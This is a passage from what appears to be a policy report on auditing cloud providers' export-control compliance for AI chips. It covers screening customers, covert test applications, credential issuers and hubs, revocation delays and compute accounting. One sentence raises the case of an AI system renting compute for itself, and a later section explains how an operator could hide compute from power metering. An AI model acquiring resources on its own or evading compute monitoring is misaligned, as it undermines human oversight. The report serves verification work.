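When the screening tool produces an alert, a reviewer has to resolve it and record the reason. Findley and colleagues report that in 2021 the president of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international rules against money laundering, complained that most compliance staff fill in forms correctly without attending to the real risks. The auditor should therefore look for patterns across many files, because each file may look complete by itself.

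Identical explanations are the easiest pattern to find, because the auditor can export all closed alerts and group them by wording. If reviewers closed 70 of 90 alerts with "customer confirmed no Chinese ownership", they probably pasted the sentence without investigating. But a standard reply can be sensible when, for example, a common surname sets off the same false alarm dozens of times. The auditor can tell the difference by asking for the documents behind a few of these replies and by checking how long the alerts stayed open, since a reviewer can't trace a parent company in 40 seconds.

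An auditor can find late approvals by comparing when a reviewer approved each customer with when the scheduler first allocated it chips. If a reviewer approved a customer on 3 March but its machines started on 24 February, the customer had a week of unchecked access. The auditor should take both times from system logs, because staff can type any date on a form. A burst of approvals just before the audit is also suspicious.

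A reviewer may close an alert without evidence and still attach a long, convincing note, so the auditor should look for a fact that the reviewer got from someone other than the customer or the salesperson. If an alert is about a Chinese parent company, an email from the customer denying it is worth keeping but doesn't resolve the alert.

Salespeople who overrule reviewers may leave fewer traces. The auditor can search for customers whom one employee rejected and another later approved, and for fields changed in between, such as a parent company's country going from China to Singapore. A refused customer may also open a new account under a slightly different name. Some reversals are legitimate because the customer produced better documents, but then the file should contain those documents, and the person who approved the customer should not earn commission on the sale. It's also worth interviewing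 reviewers without their managers present. If they have never refused anyone, the auditor should ask whether they believe they can.

### Customers with no file

Sampling customer files can miss the worst failures, because those may have left no file. A salesperson may have skipped the check, or an engineer may have opened an account as a favour. The auditor therefore also has to start from evidence of chip use and look for the customer file that should go with it.

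In Avellar and Grunewald's design, software automatically compares the reports that exporters submit with their export licences and shipment records, including customs filings, invoices and counts of serial numbers. It flags any customer above the threshold who has no report, and any report that doesn't match the records, for instance because it names the wrong facility. The design includes this comparison because exporters themselves identify which customers have crossed the threshold, an acknowledged weakness that lets a company avoid scrutiny by leaving a customer out.

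The safeguard works well for chips because a shipment creates records at customs and at other companies. It works less well for a cloud provider because renting out a machine that is already in Johor creates no customs filing. Selat's auditor would have to build the list of users from the scheduler, the bills and the login system, all of which Selat controls, and from bank statements, which Selat would find harder to alter. The auditor could sample 59 accounts from the scheduler and check that each has a customer file. The auditor should also look more closely at payments into Selat's bank account from companies that aren't on the customer list.

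The same data can reveal customers who split their orders. Three accounts might each have 300 H100s, or about 4.7 million TPP, which is below Selat's threshold for a full check. If they share a payment account or an administrator's email address, they may belong to one customer with more than 14 million TPP. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that providers make sure a legitimate legal entity stands behind every account, in case an AI system tries to rent compute for itself.

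### Applying as a false customer

In a covert test, the auditor applies to the provider under an invented identity to see whether its checks stop the application. This shows what staff do when they believe the customer is real. The best-known experiment of this kind tested firms that set up companies for clients. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each email asked what the firm would charge to form a shell company (a company with no real business of its own) and what identity documents it would need.

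The researchers assigned the customer profiles at random. The low-risk customer came from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. The corruption-risk customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk customer was, for example, a Lebanese citizen in Saudi Arabia who advised Muslim charities. Other emails mentioned the international identification rules, warned of penalties, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

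A firm passed only if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document. Of the firms' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. The researchers' counts for firms outside the separate US sample give these results for four of the profiles:

| Profile | Enquiries | Replies | Replies asking for certified ID | Replies asking for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
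| Low risk | 1,118 | 616 | 34% | 16% |
| Corruption | 429 | 199 | 33% | 19% |
| Terrorism | 425 | 178 | 37% | 13% |
| Offer to pay extra | 381 | 191 | 28% | 12% |

The remaining replies either asked for weaker identification or refused the business. Findley and colleagues report that the corruption profile significantly reduced requests for certified documents, but their figure is a share of all enquiries, including those that got no answer. Among firms that replied, the difference almost disappears. It seems safer to conclude that firms failed to tighten their checks for an obviously risky customer than that they relaxed them.

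Telling firms about the international rules made no real difference. In the US sample, mentioning that the tax authority enforced the rules cut the share of enquiries that led to an offer without any identification from 11.1% to 7.6%. Firms in tax havens were stricter than firms in developed countries. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get one offer of an anonymous company, compared with about eight in developed countries. The experiment therefore contradicts the assumption that an auditor should scrutinise every Cayman company but can accept Delaware companies without scrutiny.

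About half of the enquiries outside the US sample got no reply, possibly because the firms were refusing risky customers. To check, the researchers wrote to the silent firms under another name and asked only whether they were still in business and taking customers. More than 90% ignored that message too. A covert test of a cloud provider needs a similar control, because rejecting a front company is little evidence of effective checks if the provider would also have rejected a harmless applicant of the same size.

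The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 enquiries. Full compliance fell from 9.7% of enquiries to 5.6%, and offers requiring no identification rose from 8.7% to 10%. The two rounds covered different sets of firms, so the decline may not be real, but there was no sign that a decade of new ownership laws had helped.

Cloud providers probably have more in common with banks, which also keep serving a customer after the first check. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and tried to open accounts with internationally connected banks around the world. The banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), it also made surprisingly little difference to the banks whether a company claimed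 revenue of $500,000 or $30 million a year, and they tended to accept or reject it outright without a background check. The researchers think the banks may have been following routines. A cloud provider has more reason to investigate a big customer, since it may be reserving millions of dollars' worth of machines. But it mainly wants to know whether the customer can pay, and a rich Chinese group would pass that check.

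### Legal and ethical limits

The shell-company researchers got an ethics board's approval for the project and kept their deception small. They estimated that each firm spent three to five minutes answering. They did not buy any companies, because signing legal documents in an invented name would have been a crime. They destroyed the information that identified individual firms so that nobody could be punished for a reply.

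An auditor can't offer that last protection, because the test is meant to find out whether this particular provider fails. The test also takes up more staff time, since a request for 1,000 chips could occupy salespeople and engineers for weeks. In their later work on banks, Findley and colleagues argue that the ethics of such experiments should depend on the public good and on the value of "studying up", meaning holding rich and powerful institutions to account. That is a fair defence of testing a cloud company but a weaker one of embarrassing the junior employee who took the call, so the audit report should describe which step failed and leave out the employee's name.

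The legal problem is easier to solve with the provider's consent. Under a licence condition or audit contract, Selat could agree to covert tests at any time during the year, and only one senior person, from outside the sales department, would know the details. Without such an agreement, a private auditor who submits forged papers could be breaking the law, which may differ between Malaysia and the United States. BIS should approve each test in advance.

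Using real companies and true documents would be safer still. BIS could recruit a cooperating company whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country, have it apply through an ordinary subsidiary, and see whether Selat discovers the parent. The applicant would hide only that it doesn't want the chips. It should withdraw as soon as Selat approves it, before the scheduler allocates any machines, or the test could give a restricted-country company access it shouldn't have.

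The tests should vary the applicant's ownership and headquarters but keep the names of its staff the same. The shell-company experiment used nationality as a warning sign because the international guidelines did. A test that did this at a cloud provider would reward the provider's staff for suspecting people with Chinese names.

An auditor may need many covert tests to find a weakness. If Selat wrongly admits one in five front companies, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and the auditor would need 14 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Selat's sales staff would surely notice 14 unknown companies asking for 500 chips each. Covert tests are therefore more useful for online sign-ups and small orders, where another applicant attracts no attention. For the largest customers, the auditor has to rely on reading every file and tracing every owner.

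## Assessing credential issuers and access hubs

So far, Selat's own staff have checked its customers. Selat could instead accept another organisation's earlier check, which would spare a customer from proving who owns it to every provider it rents from. But the auditor would then find little in Selat's files except a signed message that the customer had passed. The organisation that signed the message would hold the evidence, so the audit has to cover that organisation too.

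### Issuer, holder, hub and provider

Suppose Meridian, an invented issuer, examines Selat's Thai customer and signs a digital credential for it. The credential is a list of facts, called claims, such as the company's registration number and the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Thai company, the holder, keeps the credential and presents it when it wants access to chips. Causeway, an invented hub, checks Meridian's signature and sends Selat a short-lived pass, called a token. Selat, the relying provider, decides whether to let the customer in.

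The auditor will see other names for these roles. *Common Federation Requirements*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidelines, calls the provider a "relying party" and the hub a "proxy". It divides the issuer's work between a credential service provider, which checks the facts, and an identity provider, which logs the user in, though one company can do both.

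It helps to separate establishing facts about a customer from deciding what access the customer gets. *Identity and Access Management for the Computing Continuum* (Nassar Kyriakidou, Papathanasiou et al., 2025) describes a design in which a university vouches that someone is a researcher and a city decides whether researchers may read its energy meters. Likewise, Meridian should establish where a parent company has its headquarters, and Selat should decide whether that makes the customer restricted. If the credential contained only the word "eligible", Selat couldn't tell which rule Meridian had applied, or whether BIS had changed the rule since.

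No scheme of this kind governs access to AI compute yet. The November rule doesn't provide for one, and an operator that relied on a wrong credential would still have to show BIS that it had no reason to know it was wrong. Adding a hub doesn't exempt a customer, because the rule also covers access through an intermediary, as National Law Review explains.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers refuse large amounts of compute to anyone unverified and log all use under the user's identity. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS may eventually need to accredit the platforms that screen chip buyers and set minimum standards for their data. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have let a US reseller adopt its provider's identity programme, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). This would have let companies share a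 procedure, which falls short of sharing the results of a check.

A hub already controls logins to at least one large AI machine. In *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024) describe the system they built for Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. At the H100's rating, the chips total about 86 million TPP, or seven times BIS's threshold. Most researchers log in with their university accounts through MyAccessID, a hub run by GÉANT, the association of European research networks. Even with a login, registration fails unless someone has already given the person a place on an approved project.

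According to *Isambard-AI* (2024), a paper on the supercomputer's design, the hub passes on the user's name, institution and institutional email address. Those details suit academic research, but an export auditor couldn't use them to find out who owns a company. Isambard-AI shows that a hub can work at this scale, while the evidence on how issuers and hubs fail comes from government logins, website certificates and email.

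### Assurance levels, and who checks the issuers

A provider can't investigate every issuer, so identity schemes grade them. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), whose latest revision came out in July 2025, use three separate scales, each with three levels:

- Identity assurance measures how thoroughly the issuer established who the applicant was.
- Authentication assurance measures how sure the system is that the person logging in is the one who applied.
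- Federation assurance measures how well the message from the issuer to the provider resists forgery and reuse.

An issuer that advertises "level 2" should have to say which scale it means, because a customer might earn a high identity level by showing a passport to a trained examiner and then log in with a password shared across the office.

The guidelines are also about people, so they could help Selat verify the identity of the person ordering 500 chips, but not find out who owns that person's employer. A compute scheme would need a fourth scale for corporate ownership, which nobody seems to have written. It might run from a simple registry extract to a full trace of the ultimate parent, with documents for each link.

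NIST writes the identity guidelines but doesn't inspect private issuers. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for federal agencies, links general security controls to those guidelines in *Mapping of NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5 Identification and Authentication Controls* (2024). An auditor may be able to use this mapping to reuse some existing security work. GSA describes it as only a general indication of coverage, so a good security report can shorten the audit of an issuer but can't replace it.

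The EU has gone further and made audits compulsory for "qualified" trust services, whose signatures and attestations carry the most legal weight. Under its eIDAS regulation, an accredited assessor must audit each qualified issuer at least every 24 months, at the issuer's expense. The issuer must send the report to the national supervisor within three working days of receiving it. The supervisor can also order an audit at any time, and amendments made in 2024 let it send an observer to planned audits. An issuer can't start offering qualified services until its country's public trusted list shows its qualified status. Software can read these lists, so a provider like Selat could check an issuer's status automatically at every login.

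The UK's digital identity and attributes trust framework is voluntary. Private assessors certify companies against its rules, and a 2025 law gave it a statutory basis and a public register. The framework is useful for auditing access to compute because it covers hubs, which it calls "orchestration service providers", as well as issuers. Assessors would therefore audit a hub against its own criteria rather than the issuers'.

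In both schemes the company under assessment usually hires its own assessor. Gujarat's pollution auditors lied under the same arrangement. Accreditation and a supervisor who reads the reports should help. But a lot can go wrong at an issuer in 24 months, so a regulator of compute would probably want shorter intervals between assessments, with surprise tests in between.

### Did the issuer check the right company?

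To test Meridian's identity proofing, the auditor picks credentials at random from its register and repeats the ownership check for each, as with Selat's customer files.

The auditor should also apply for a credential to check that Meridian takes every step its advertised level requires, because an issuer may claim a level without meeting it. For example, GSA runs Login.gov, which gives the public one account for many US agencies, and GSA officials told those agencies that the service met identity assurance level 2. Under the NIST guidelines of the time, that level required a physical or biometric comparison between the applicant and the photo on an identity document. In March 2023, GSA's inspector general reported that Login.gov had never made this comparison for its customer agencies.

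GSA defensibly stopped work on face matching in 2021 over worries that it would treat some groups unfairly. But officials didn't tell the agencies using Login.gov until early 2022, and GSA billed them more than $10 million for services that were supposed to include face matching. In 2024 an outside body certified a version of Login.gov that does compare faces.

An auditor could have discovered the problem just by opening one test account, because no step compared a face with a photo. The agencies instead relied on a written statement of the level from a part of government they had no reason to distrust.

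An issuer can check a company correctly and still give the company's credential to the wrong person. For each sampled credential, the auditor should ask Meridian how it knew that the person who collected it was authorised to act for the company, then confirm this with a director, using contact details the auditor has found independently. Meridian also needs to ensure that a credential stops working when its holder leaves the company. Otherwise, a dismissed employee of the Thai company could keep ordering chips in its name. Isambard-AI has a similar safeguard, where a university login stops working when the university no longer recognises the user as a member.

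A company can also lend its credential on purpose. *Compact and Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Credentials* (Buldini, Mazzocca et al., 2025) lists such collusion among the threats to digital credentials. The usual defence is to tie the credential to a secret key that only the holder has, and to make the holder sign a fresh random number with it at each use. The auditor can copy a test credential to a second computer without the key and try to log in, which should fail. The holder could still lend the key too, so large customers should keep it in a physical device that they would have to hand over.

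### Protecting the key that signs the credentials

Providers trust a credential because of the issuer's digital signature, so anyone who can use the issuer's signing key can invent customers. DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued certificates that browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. In July 2011 an intruder made its systems sign at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate, which someone was apparently using to read Iranians' email.

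DigiNotar had passed its audits and was certified against the European standard for issuers of qualified certificates. Yet Fox-IT found that its certificate servers all belonged to one Windows network, that an administrator could access them all with a single weak password, and that the servers it examined had no antivirus software. Assessors might have missed all of this by reading policies, but they would have found some of it by trying to reach a signing server from an ordinary office computer.

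DigiNotar kept its signing keys in special hardware that makes them very hard to copy. The intruder could use the keys without copying them, because once staff have activated such a device, it signs whatever the connected server sends it. An auditor of Meridian should therefore ask who can activate the device, how long it stays active, and whether each activation requires two people.

The most useful test is to compare the number of signatures on the device's own counter with the number of approved applications in Meridian's case records. If the device signed 1,240 credentials in a month and staff approved 1,228, someone has to explain the other 12. Renewals and test credentials may account for them, but the auditor should see each one. At DigiNotar, investigators found serial numbers that matched no certificate in the company's records.

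The logs were also inconclusive. DigiNotar stored most of them on servers the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so investigators could conclude nothing from a missing entry. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, without telling the public. It missed the Google certificate, which stayed valid until an Iranian user reported a browser warning in late August. The browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

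### Issuing, renewing and revoking

At Meridian, the employee who investigates a company should not be able to issue its credential alone. The auditor can test this by asking a junior employee to try it in a test system. The auditor should also check whether Meridian can list everything it signed between two given times. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) points out that a credential from a compromised system stays valid however short the compromise was. After an hour-long intrusion, Meridian would have to find and revoke that hour's credentials quickly, and the auditor can require it to practise doing so.

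Every credential should have an expiry date, because a customer's owners can change. If Meridian issues one for a year and a Chinese group buys the customer the next day, the credential could be wrong for 364 days. Shorter terms reduce the risk but cost more, and they may tempt staff to renew without checking. The auditor tests for this by comparing each renewal date with the dates on the ownership documents behind it. A credential renewed in June using a shareholder list from the previous March is little better than an expired one.

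Revocation cancels a credential before it expires. EU law requires qualified issuers to publish a certificate's revocation within 24 hours of receiving the request. The auditor can measure this interval from Meridian's records, but those cover only revocations that happened. To find revocations that Meridian missed, the auditor should collect published reports of company takeovers from the past year, identify those involving Meridian's customers, and check whether Meridian reacted.

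A provider also needs to know when a credential is no longer valid. *Enabling SSI-Compliant Use of EUDI Wallet Credentials through Trusted Execution Environment* (Sitouah, Bruschi and De Cillis, 2026) examines Italy's version of the EU's new digital identity wallet. To accept a credential there, a verifier checks a chain of signatures and asks an online service about the status of each organisation in the chain. If any of those services is down, the verifier may be unable to confirm the credential.

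When the status service is down, a provider might let an impatient customer in anyway. The auditor should switch off the service in a test system and check that the system refuses new requests involving thousands of chips until the service comes back.

Many of the status answers described in Sitouah and De Cillis's paper are unsigned, which saves computation but means a verifier can't easily prove later what answer it received. Selat might truthfully say that Meridian's service reported "active" on 3 March, and Meridian might deny it. A compute scheme should require signed and dated answers, and both sides should keep them.

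### What a hub adds

A hub's first job is to send each user to the right issuer and return the result to the right provider, so it needs a list of the issuers it accepts. According to NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs*, the entries must identify each issuer exactly, with no wildcards that would admit every address under a domain. The auditor can compare Causeway's list with its signed agreements and ask about any issuer that has no agreement.

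Long lists of issuers are hard to police. The network behind MyAccessID connects more than 80 national and regional federations with over 8,000 issuers and services, and Alam and colleagues describe its weak control over issuers' assurance as one of its main challenges. They also had to set up an "Identity Provider of Last Resort" for users from organisations outside the network, including the UK's AI Safety Institute. A commercial hub would probably need a similar provider. The auditor should take a larger sample of its users, because staff may have to vet them by hand.

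Someone also has to decide which issuers may join. NIST calls whoever does this a federation authority and treats the role as separate from the hub's, although one company can fill both. A hub that earns a fee on each login has a reason to admit a lax issuer with many customers. If Causeway fills both roles, the auditor should check who approved each issuer and whether those people report to the sales department.

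A hub can lose identifying details when it passes on a customer's credentials. Two issuers may each have a customer number 1047, so NIST requires providers to read the number together with the issuer's name. But the token that reaches Selat names Causeway, the hub, as its issuer, because Causeway signed it. If Causeway drops Meridian's name and keeps only the number, Selat could confuse two companies. The auditor can test for this with two dummy customers from different issuers that share a number.

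The hub also translates assurance levels. Under NIST's rule for the federation scale, the lowest level on the path applies. If the issuer's connection to the hub is level 1 and the hub's connection to the provider would otherwise be level 2, the hub has to report level 1. The same rule makes sense for identity and authentication. Translating between countries takes more judgement, since the UK's "medium" confidence and NIST's level 2 rest on different evidence. The auditor should ask for Causeway's conversion table, then log in through its weakest issuer and check what level Selat receives.

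Selat depends on the hub's honesty here because it may never see the original credential. *interID* (Yildiz and Küpper, 2026) presents a hub that checks credentials from several kinds of digital wallet and sends each client an ordinary login token. This design is attractive because a client needs about 180 lines of standard code and none for checking credentials. The paper also identifies 11 ways to attack such a hub, seven of which are not on the standard list of threats to login systems. An attacker might change which proof the hub requests, forge the result of a check, or reach one client's data through another client's account.

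They propose defences against all 11, but support them with an analysis of threats, not with attempted break-ins. An auditor of Causeway should attempt the break-ins, and could start by presenting a revoked credential, a credential from an unlisted issuer and a presentation recorded the week before. None of these should produce a token.

Two other jobs are logging and ending sessions. On Isambard-AI, software managed by the university's central IT department, not the supercomputer team, copies login records to a separate security system, and an outside firm watches for threats around the clock. People outside the team can also use a "kill switch" to cut off one user or everyone. DigiNotar lacked this kind of separation. An auditor can test for this separation by asking a hub administrator to delete a log entry, then checking whether the entry remains in the outside copy.

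### Why one fault reaches every provider

If ten providers check customers independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly admitting a certain front company, the company gets into one provider on average and has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting into at least one. If all ten rely on one hub with the same error rate, the average is still one, but the company has a 90% chance of getting into none and a 10% chance of getting into all ten.

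A hub therefore makes this kind of failure less frequent but much larger. The size is worrying for compute because the front company could combine ten allocations that each look modest to their provider. But a regulator can examine one hub far more closely than ten providers, and whether a hub is worthwhile seems to depend on whether anyone actually examines it that closely.

A break-in is worse than a mistaken check because the attacker can skip the check. In 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge login tokens for email accounts. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the Commerce Secretary. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, published its review of the attack in 2024.

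The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced these keys by hand and had stopped doing so after the process caused a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff that an old key was still in use. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's email system checked tokens made it work for government and business accounts as well. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key.

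Selat's auditor should therefore ask for every key that Selat's systems accept, which may outnumber the keys Causeway believes it is using. Each key needs an owner, a permitted purpose and a retirement date. NIST requires a provider to tie each key to its issuer's identity. To test whether Selat enforces each key's purpose, the auditor can sign a token with a valid test key meant for another purpose and present it to Selat. If Selat checks only that the signature is genuine, it will accept the token.

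The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using detailed mailbox logs that it paid extra for and an alert its own staff had written. Many other victims didn't have those logs. A provider that relies on a hub should keep its own record of every token it accepts and regularly compare it with the hub's record of tokens issued. A forged token would appear in Selat's record but not in Causeway's.

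### How long a revoked customer can stay

Suppose Meridian learns on Monday that a Chinese group has bought the Thai company, and revokes its credential at 09:00. The news takes 6 hours to reach Causeway, and a session at Selat lasts 12 hours. The worst case is a login just before the hub finds out:

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Meridian revokes the credential | Meridian's signed revocation record |
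| Monday 14:59 | The customer logs in, and Causeway still treats the credential as valid | Causeway's login record and the status answer it relied on |
| Monday 15:00 | The revocation reaches Causeway | Causeway's record of receipt |
| Tuesday 02:59 | The session ends | Selat's own session record |

**Longest access after revocation = delay + session length = 6 + 12 = 18 hours**

If Meridian also took the full 24 hours that EU law allows qualified issuers, the customer could stay connected for 42 hours after someone requested revocation.

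The formula assumes one session. A login through a hub involves two transactions, one between the issuer and the hub and one between the hub and the provider, and each may start its own session. If Causeway's session also lasts 12 hours, the customer could use it at 02:58 on Tuesday to start a new session at Selat without presenting the credential again. The longest access would then be 6 + 12 + 12, or 30 hours. The auditor should ask for both session limits, because a provider may know only its own.

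Ending a session may not stop a customer's jobs either. A customer can submit a training job at 02:58, and it may run for a week with nobody logged in. The auditor therefore needs the scheduler's record of when the customer's last job stopped, as well as the login records. The clocks used for these records must agree, since an error of a few minutes could put the last login on the wrong side of the revocation.

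In 18 hours, 500 H100s provide 9,000 chip-hours, worth $45,000 at $5 per chip-hour. Heim and Egan estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, so the customer would get roughly 0.01% of that. This is a small loss of compute, but 18 hours could still be ample time to copy out a model that the customer had already trained.

Selat can shorten the wait in several ways. If news of a revocation reached Causeway in 5 minutes but sessions still lasted 12 hours, the maximum wait would fall only to 12 hours and 5 minutes. If Causeway instead told Selat to end open sessions as soon as it heard, the maximum would be about 6 hours. Nassar Kyriakidou and colleagues check for revocation at every access request, which could bring the maximum close to zero if the revocation data is up to date. But a hub that did this would depend on the issuer's service for every request.

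The auditor should test the 6-hour figure instead of taking it from a manual. To do this, the auditor can have Meridian revoke dummy credentials at random times, including a Saturday night, and measure how long each one keeps working. The report should give the longest time as well as the average, since a customer who knows that revocation is coming will exploit the slowest case.

### What a hub learns about its users

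Causeway would know which companies log in to which providers, and when. A developer that suddenly starts using three new providers may be about to train a large model, which would be valuable information to its competitors. NIST warns that a hub can build profiles that neither the issuer nor the provider could build alone, and that an attacker who compromises the hub can see the same information. The executive order behind the 2024 cloud proposal also called for limits on third parties' access to customers' identity data (text reproduced by Justia, 2024).

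A hub can also keep Meridian from learning which providers its customers use, and it can give each provider a different code for the same customer so that two providers can't match their records. The codes don't help much if the token also contains the company's name or an employee's email address, and the hub can usually connect the codes because it made them.

Selective disclosure reduces what everyone sees. In the common version that Buldini and colleagues describe, the issuer adds a random string, called a salt, to each claim. It then converts each salted claim to a fixed-length code, called a hash, which nobody can practically reverse, and signs the list of hashes. To prove one claim, the holder reveals that claim and its salt. The provider recalculates the hash and looks for it in the signed list. If the issuer didn't add salts, a provider could hash the names of likely countries and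 see which one matched a hash in the list.

The Thai company could then prove the location of its ultimate parent without revealing its shareholders or directors. The provider can still count the hidden claims, however. If Meridian added one claim per shareholder, for instance, the provider could tell roughly how many shareholders there were. Buldini and colleagues avoid this by combining all the claims into one value of fixed size. Their version also makes the message to the provider 93% smaller when a holder reveals one claim out of 100, and 27% smaller when it reveals them all.

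This privacy makes investigation harder. Selat's Singaporean and Thai customers belong to the same Chinese group. If each reveals only that its parent is in a restricted country, Selat can't tell that they share a parent, so nobody can calculate the group's total of more than 14 million TPP. Selat also couldn't reassess the customers if BIS changed its definition of a parent company. It is also unclear whether such a limited proof would count as "sufficient" information for a supplier under the November rule.

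Meridian could remedy this by giving all subsidiaries of a group the same code, which would reveal that they are related but not who owns them. NIST allows a defined set of providers to share codes in a similar way if they first assess the privacy risks. All issuers would have to use the same code for a group, or the group could hide the relationship by getting one subsidiary's credential from Meridian and another's from a rival.

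Meridian should also keep the full ownership file for at least the five years that US export rules require of companies, and Causeway should keep the records that connect its codes to real customers. Neither company alone could then identify a customer's activity, but a regulator with a documented reason could ask both. To check that this works, the auditor can pick a login from eight months ago and ask the two companies to identify the customer behind it.

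## Checking compute records and hardware

A customer can pass every identity check and still use far more compute than its provider reports. Selat might record 900 chips as 600, or leave an account out of its records. To test these records, the auditor works out how much compute each customer had and whether the totals fit what Selat's machines could have done. The auditor then checks that the machines are there. Researchers have tried some of the technical checks on AI chips, usually one chip at a time. The inspection methods come mostly from export control and nuclear safeguards.

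### Calculating a customer's compute

Heim and colleagues call this work compute accounting, and Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for it:

**Compute = peak rate × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips**

The peak rate is how many operations a chip could do per second if nothing ever held it up. Utilisation is the fraction of that rate it actually reaches. An H100 has a peak rate of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A customer that rents 1,000 of them for 30 days has them for 2,592,000 seconds, so at 40% utilisation:

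**989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 = 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations**

At 30% utilisation the answer is 0.8 × 10²⁴, and at 50% it is 1.3 × 10²⁴.

The chip count and the hours come from billing data, which customers can hardly alter. Utilisation is the least reliable input. A provider can read it from counters on the chips, infer it from power use, or assume a figure. If the customer rents bare machines and runs all its own software, the provider may not be able to read the counters. An auditor should therefore ask where Selat's utilisation figure came from and also report the result at 100% utilisation, which for this customer is 2.6 × 10²⁴.

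A chip's peak rate depends on the number format, so a ceiling calculated from that rate isn't firm. The A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones. A customer that switches to a shorter format can double its operations without renting another chip, so the auditor should state which format the calculation assumes.

Utilisation matters for rules about total operations, such as the old 10²⁶ reporting threshold or a licence condition that caps a customer's use. It doesn't affect BIS's TPP threshold, which counts chips even when they are idle.

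### Making the hours add up

Selat's 5,000 chips could run for 3.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The auditor takes that total and subtracts everything Selat can explain:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Billed to customers | 2,900,000 |
| Free trials and credits | 60,000 |
| Selat's own testing | 100,000 |
| Repairs and maintenance | 180,000 |
| Idle | 270,000 |
| Unexplained | 90,000 |
| Total capacity | 3,600,000 |

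Auditors need to check the first line customer by customer, comparing the scheduler's allocation log with the bills. If an allocation was never billed, the job may have crashed and Selat didn't charge for it, or Selat may have given the compute as a favour to someone who isn't on the customer list. A customer who was billed without an allocation may only have reserved chips and never used them.

If the other lines are right, the 90,000 unexplained chip-hours are the most anyone could have used for hidden work. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of 10²⁶ and too few to train a frontier model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the goal of this exercise as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

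The same gap gives less assurance about BIS's threshold. The 90,000 chip-hours could be 125 chips running all month or 1,250 chips, totaling 19.8 million TPP, running for three days. The auditor therefore has to reconcile the hours for each day and site.

A dishonest provider would most likely hide a customer in the "idle" line, and the obvious test is power use. If a busy chip draws 500 watts more than an idle one, and all 270,000 idle hours were really busy, Selat would have used an extra 135 megawatt-hours. That is less than 4% of a monthly electricity bill of perhaps 3,500 megawatt-hours, and hot weather could explain the difference. Meters on individual racks would be far more useful, because it is hard to explain why a supposedly idle rack is drawing full power.

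Even metering power may fail to catch an operator who plans for it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that energy per operation varies a lot on an A100. Of the work they tried, 8-bit arithmetic on zeros used the least energy, about 0.8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and 32-bit arithmetic on numbers chosen to waste energy used the most, 19.5. An operator could run its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work.

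In the worst case they calculated, the declared 16-bit work fills 42% of the time. The chip could spend the other 58% on hidden 8-bit work, which runs twice as fast, so the hidden work could equal 116% of the chip's total 16-bit capacity. This is an upper limit that a real operator may never reach, but they also constructed a schedule that hid 41%. When the verifier could rerun the declared work and the operator had to accept other restrictions, the limit fell to about 6%. For Selat, then, a power bill that doesn't fit the logs is a good reason to ask questions, but one that fits does little to rule out hidden work.

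Problems can remain even when an account has no unexplained hours. Selat's Singaporean and Thai customers pay for every hour, so their use reconciles, but Selat may need a licence to serve them. And if Selat omitted 500 chips from its inventory, along with the customer who rents them, both sides of the account would shrink by the same amount and still match. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate job from accounting for the known ones.

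### Telling training from inference

BIS counts chips toward its threshold regardless of what they are running, but an auditor may still want to check a customer's claims about how it uses them. A customer that says it only does inference, which means running a finished model for users, shouldn't be training a new one.

Providers can often recognise a large training run without reading the customer's code. Heim and colleagues expect such a run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between the machines and little traffic to the outside. Providers often already collect data on chip use and network traffic to keep their clusters working well.

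Software can classify jobs automatically. On a public dataset from MIT, classifiers reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues warn that a 5% error rate may still be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If a provider runs 1,000 large jobs a month and 10 are forbidden, software that is right 95% of the time would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 50 innocent ones.

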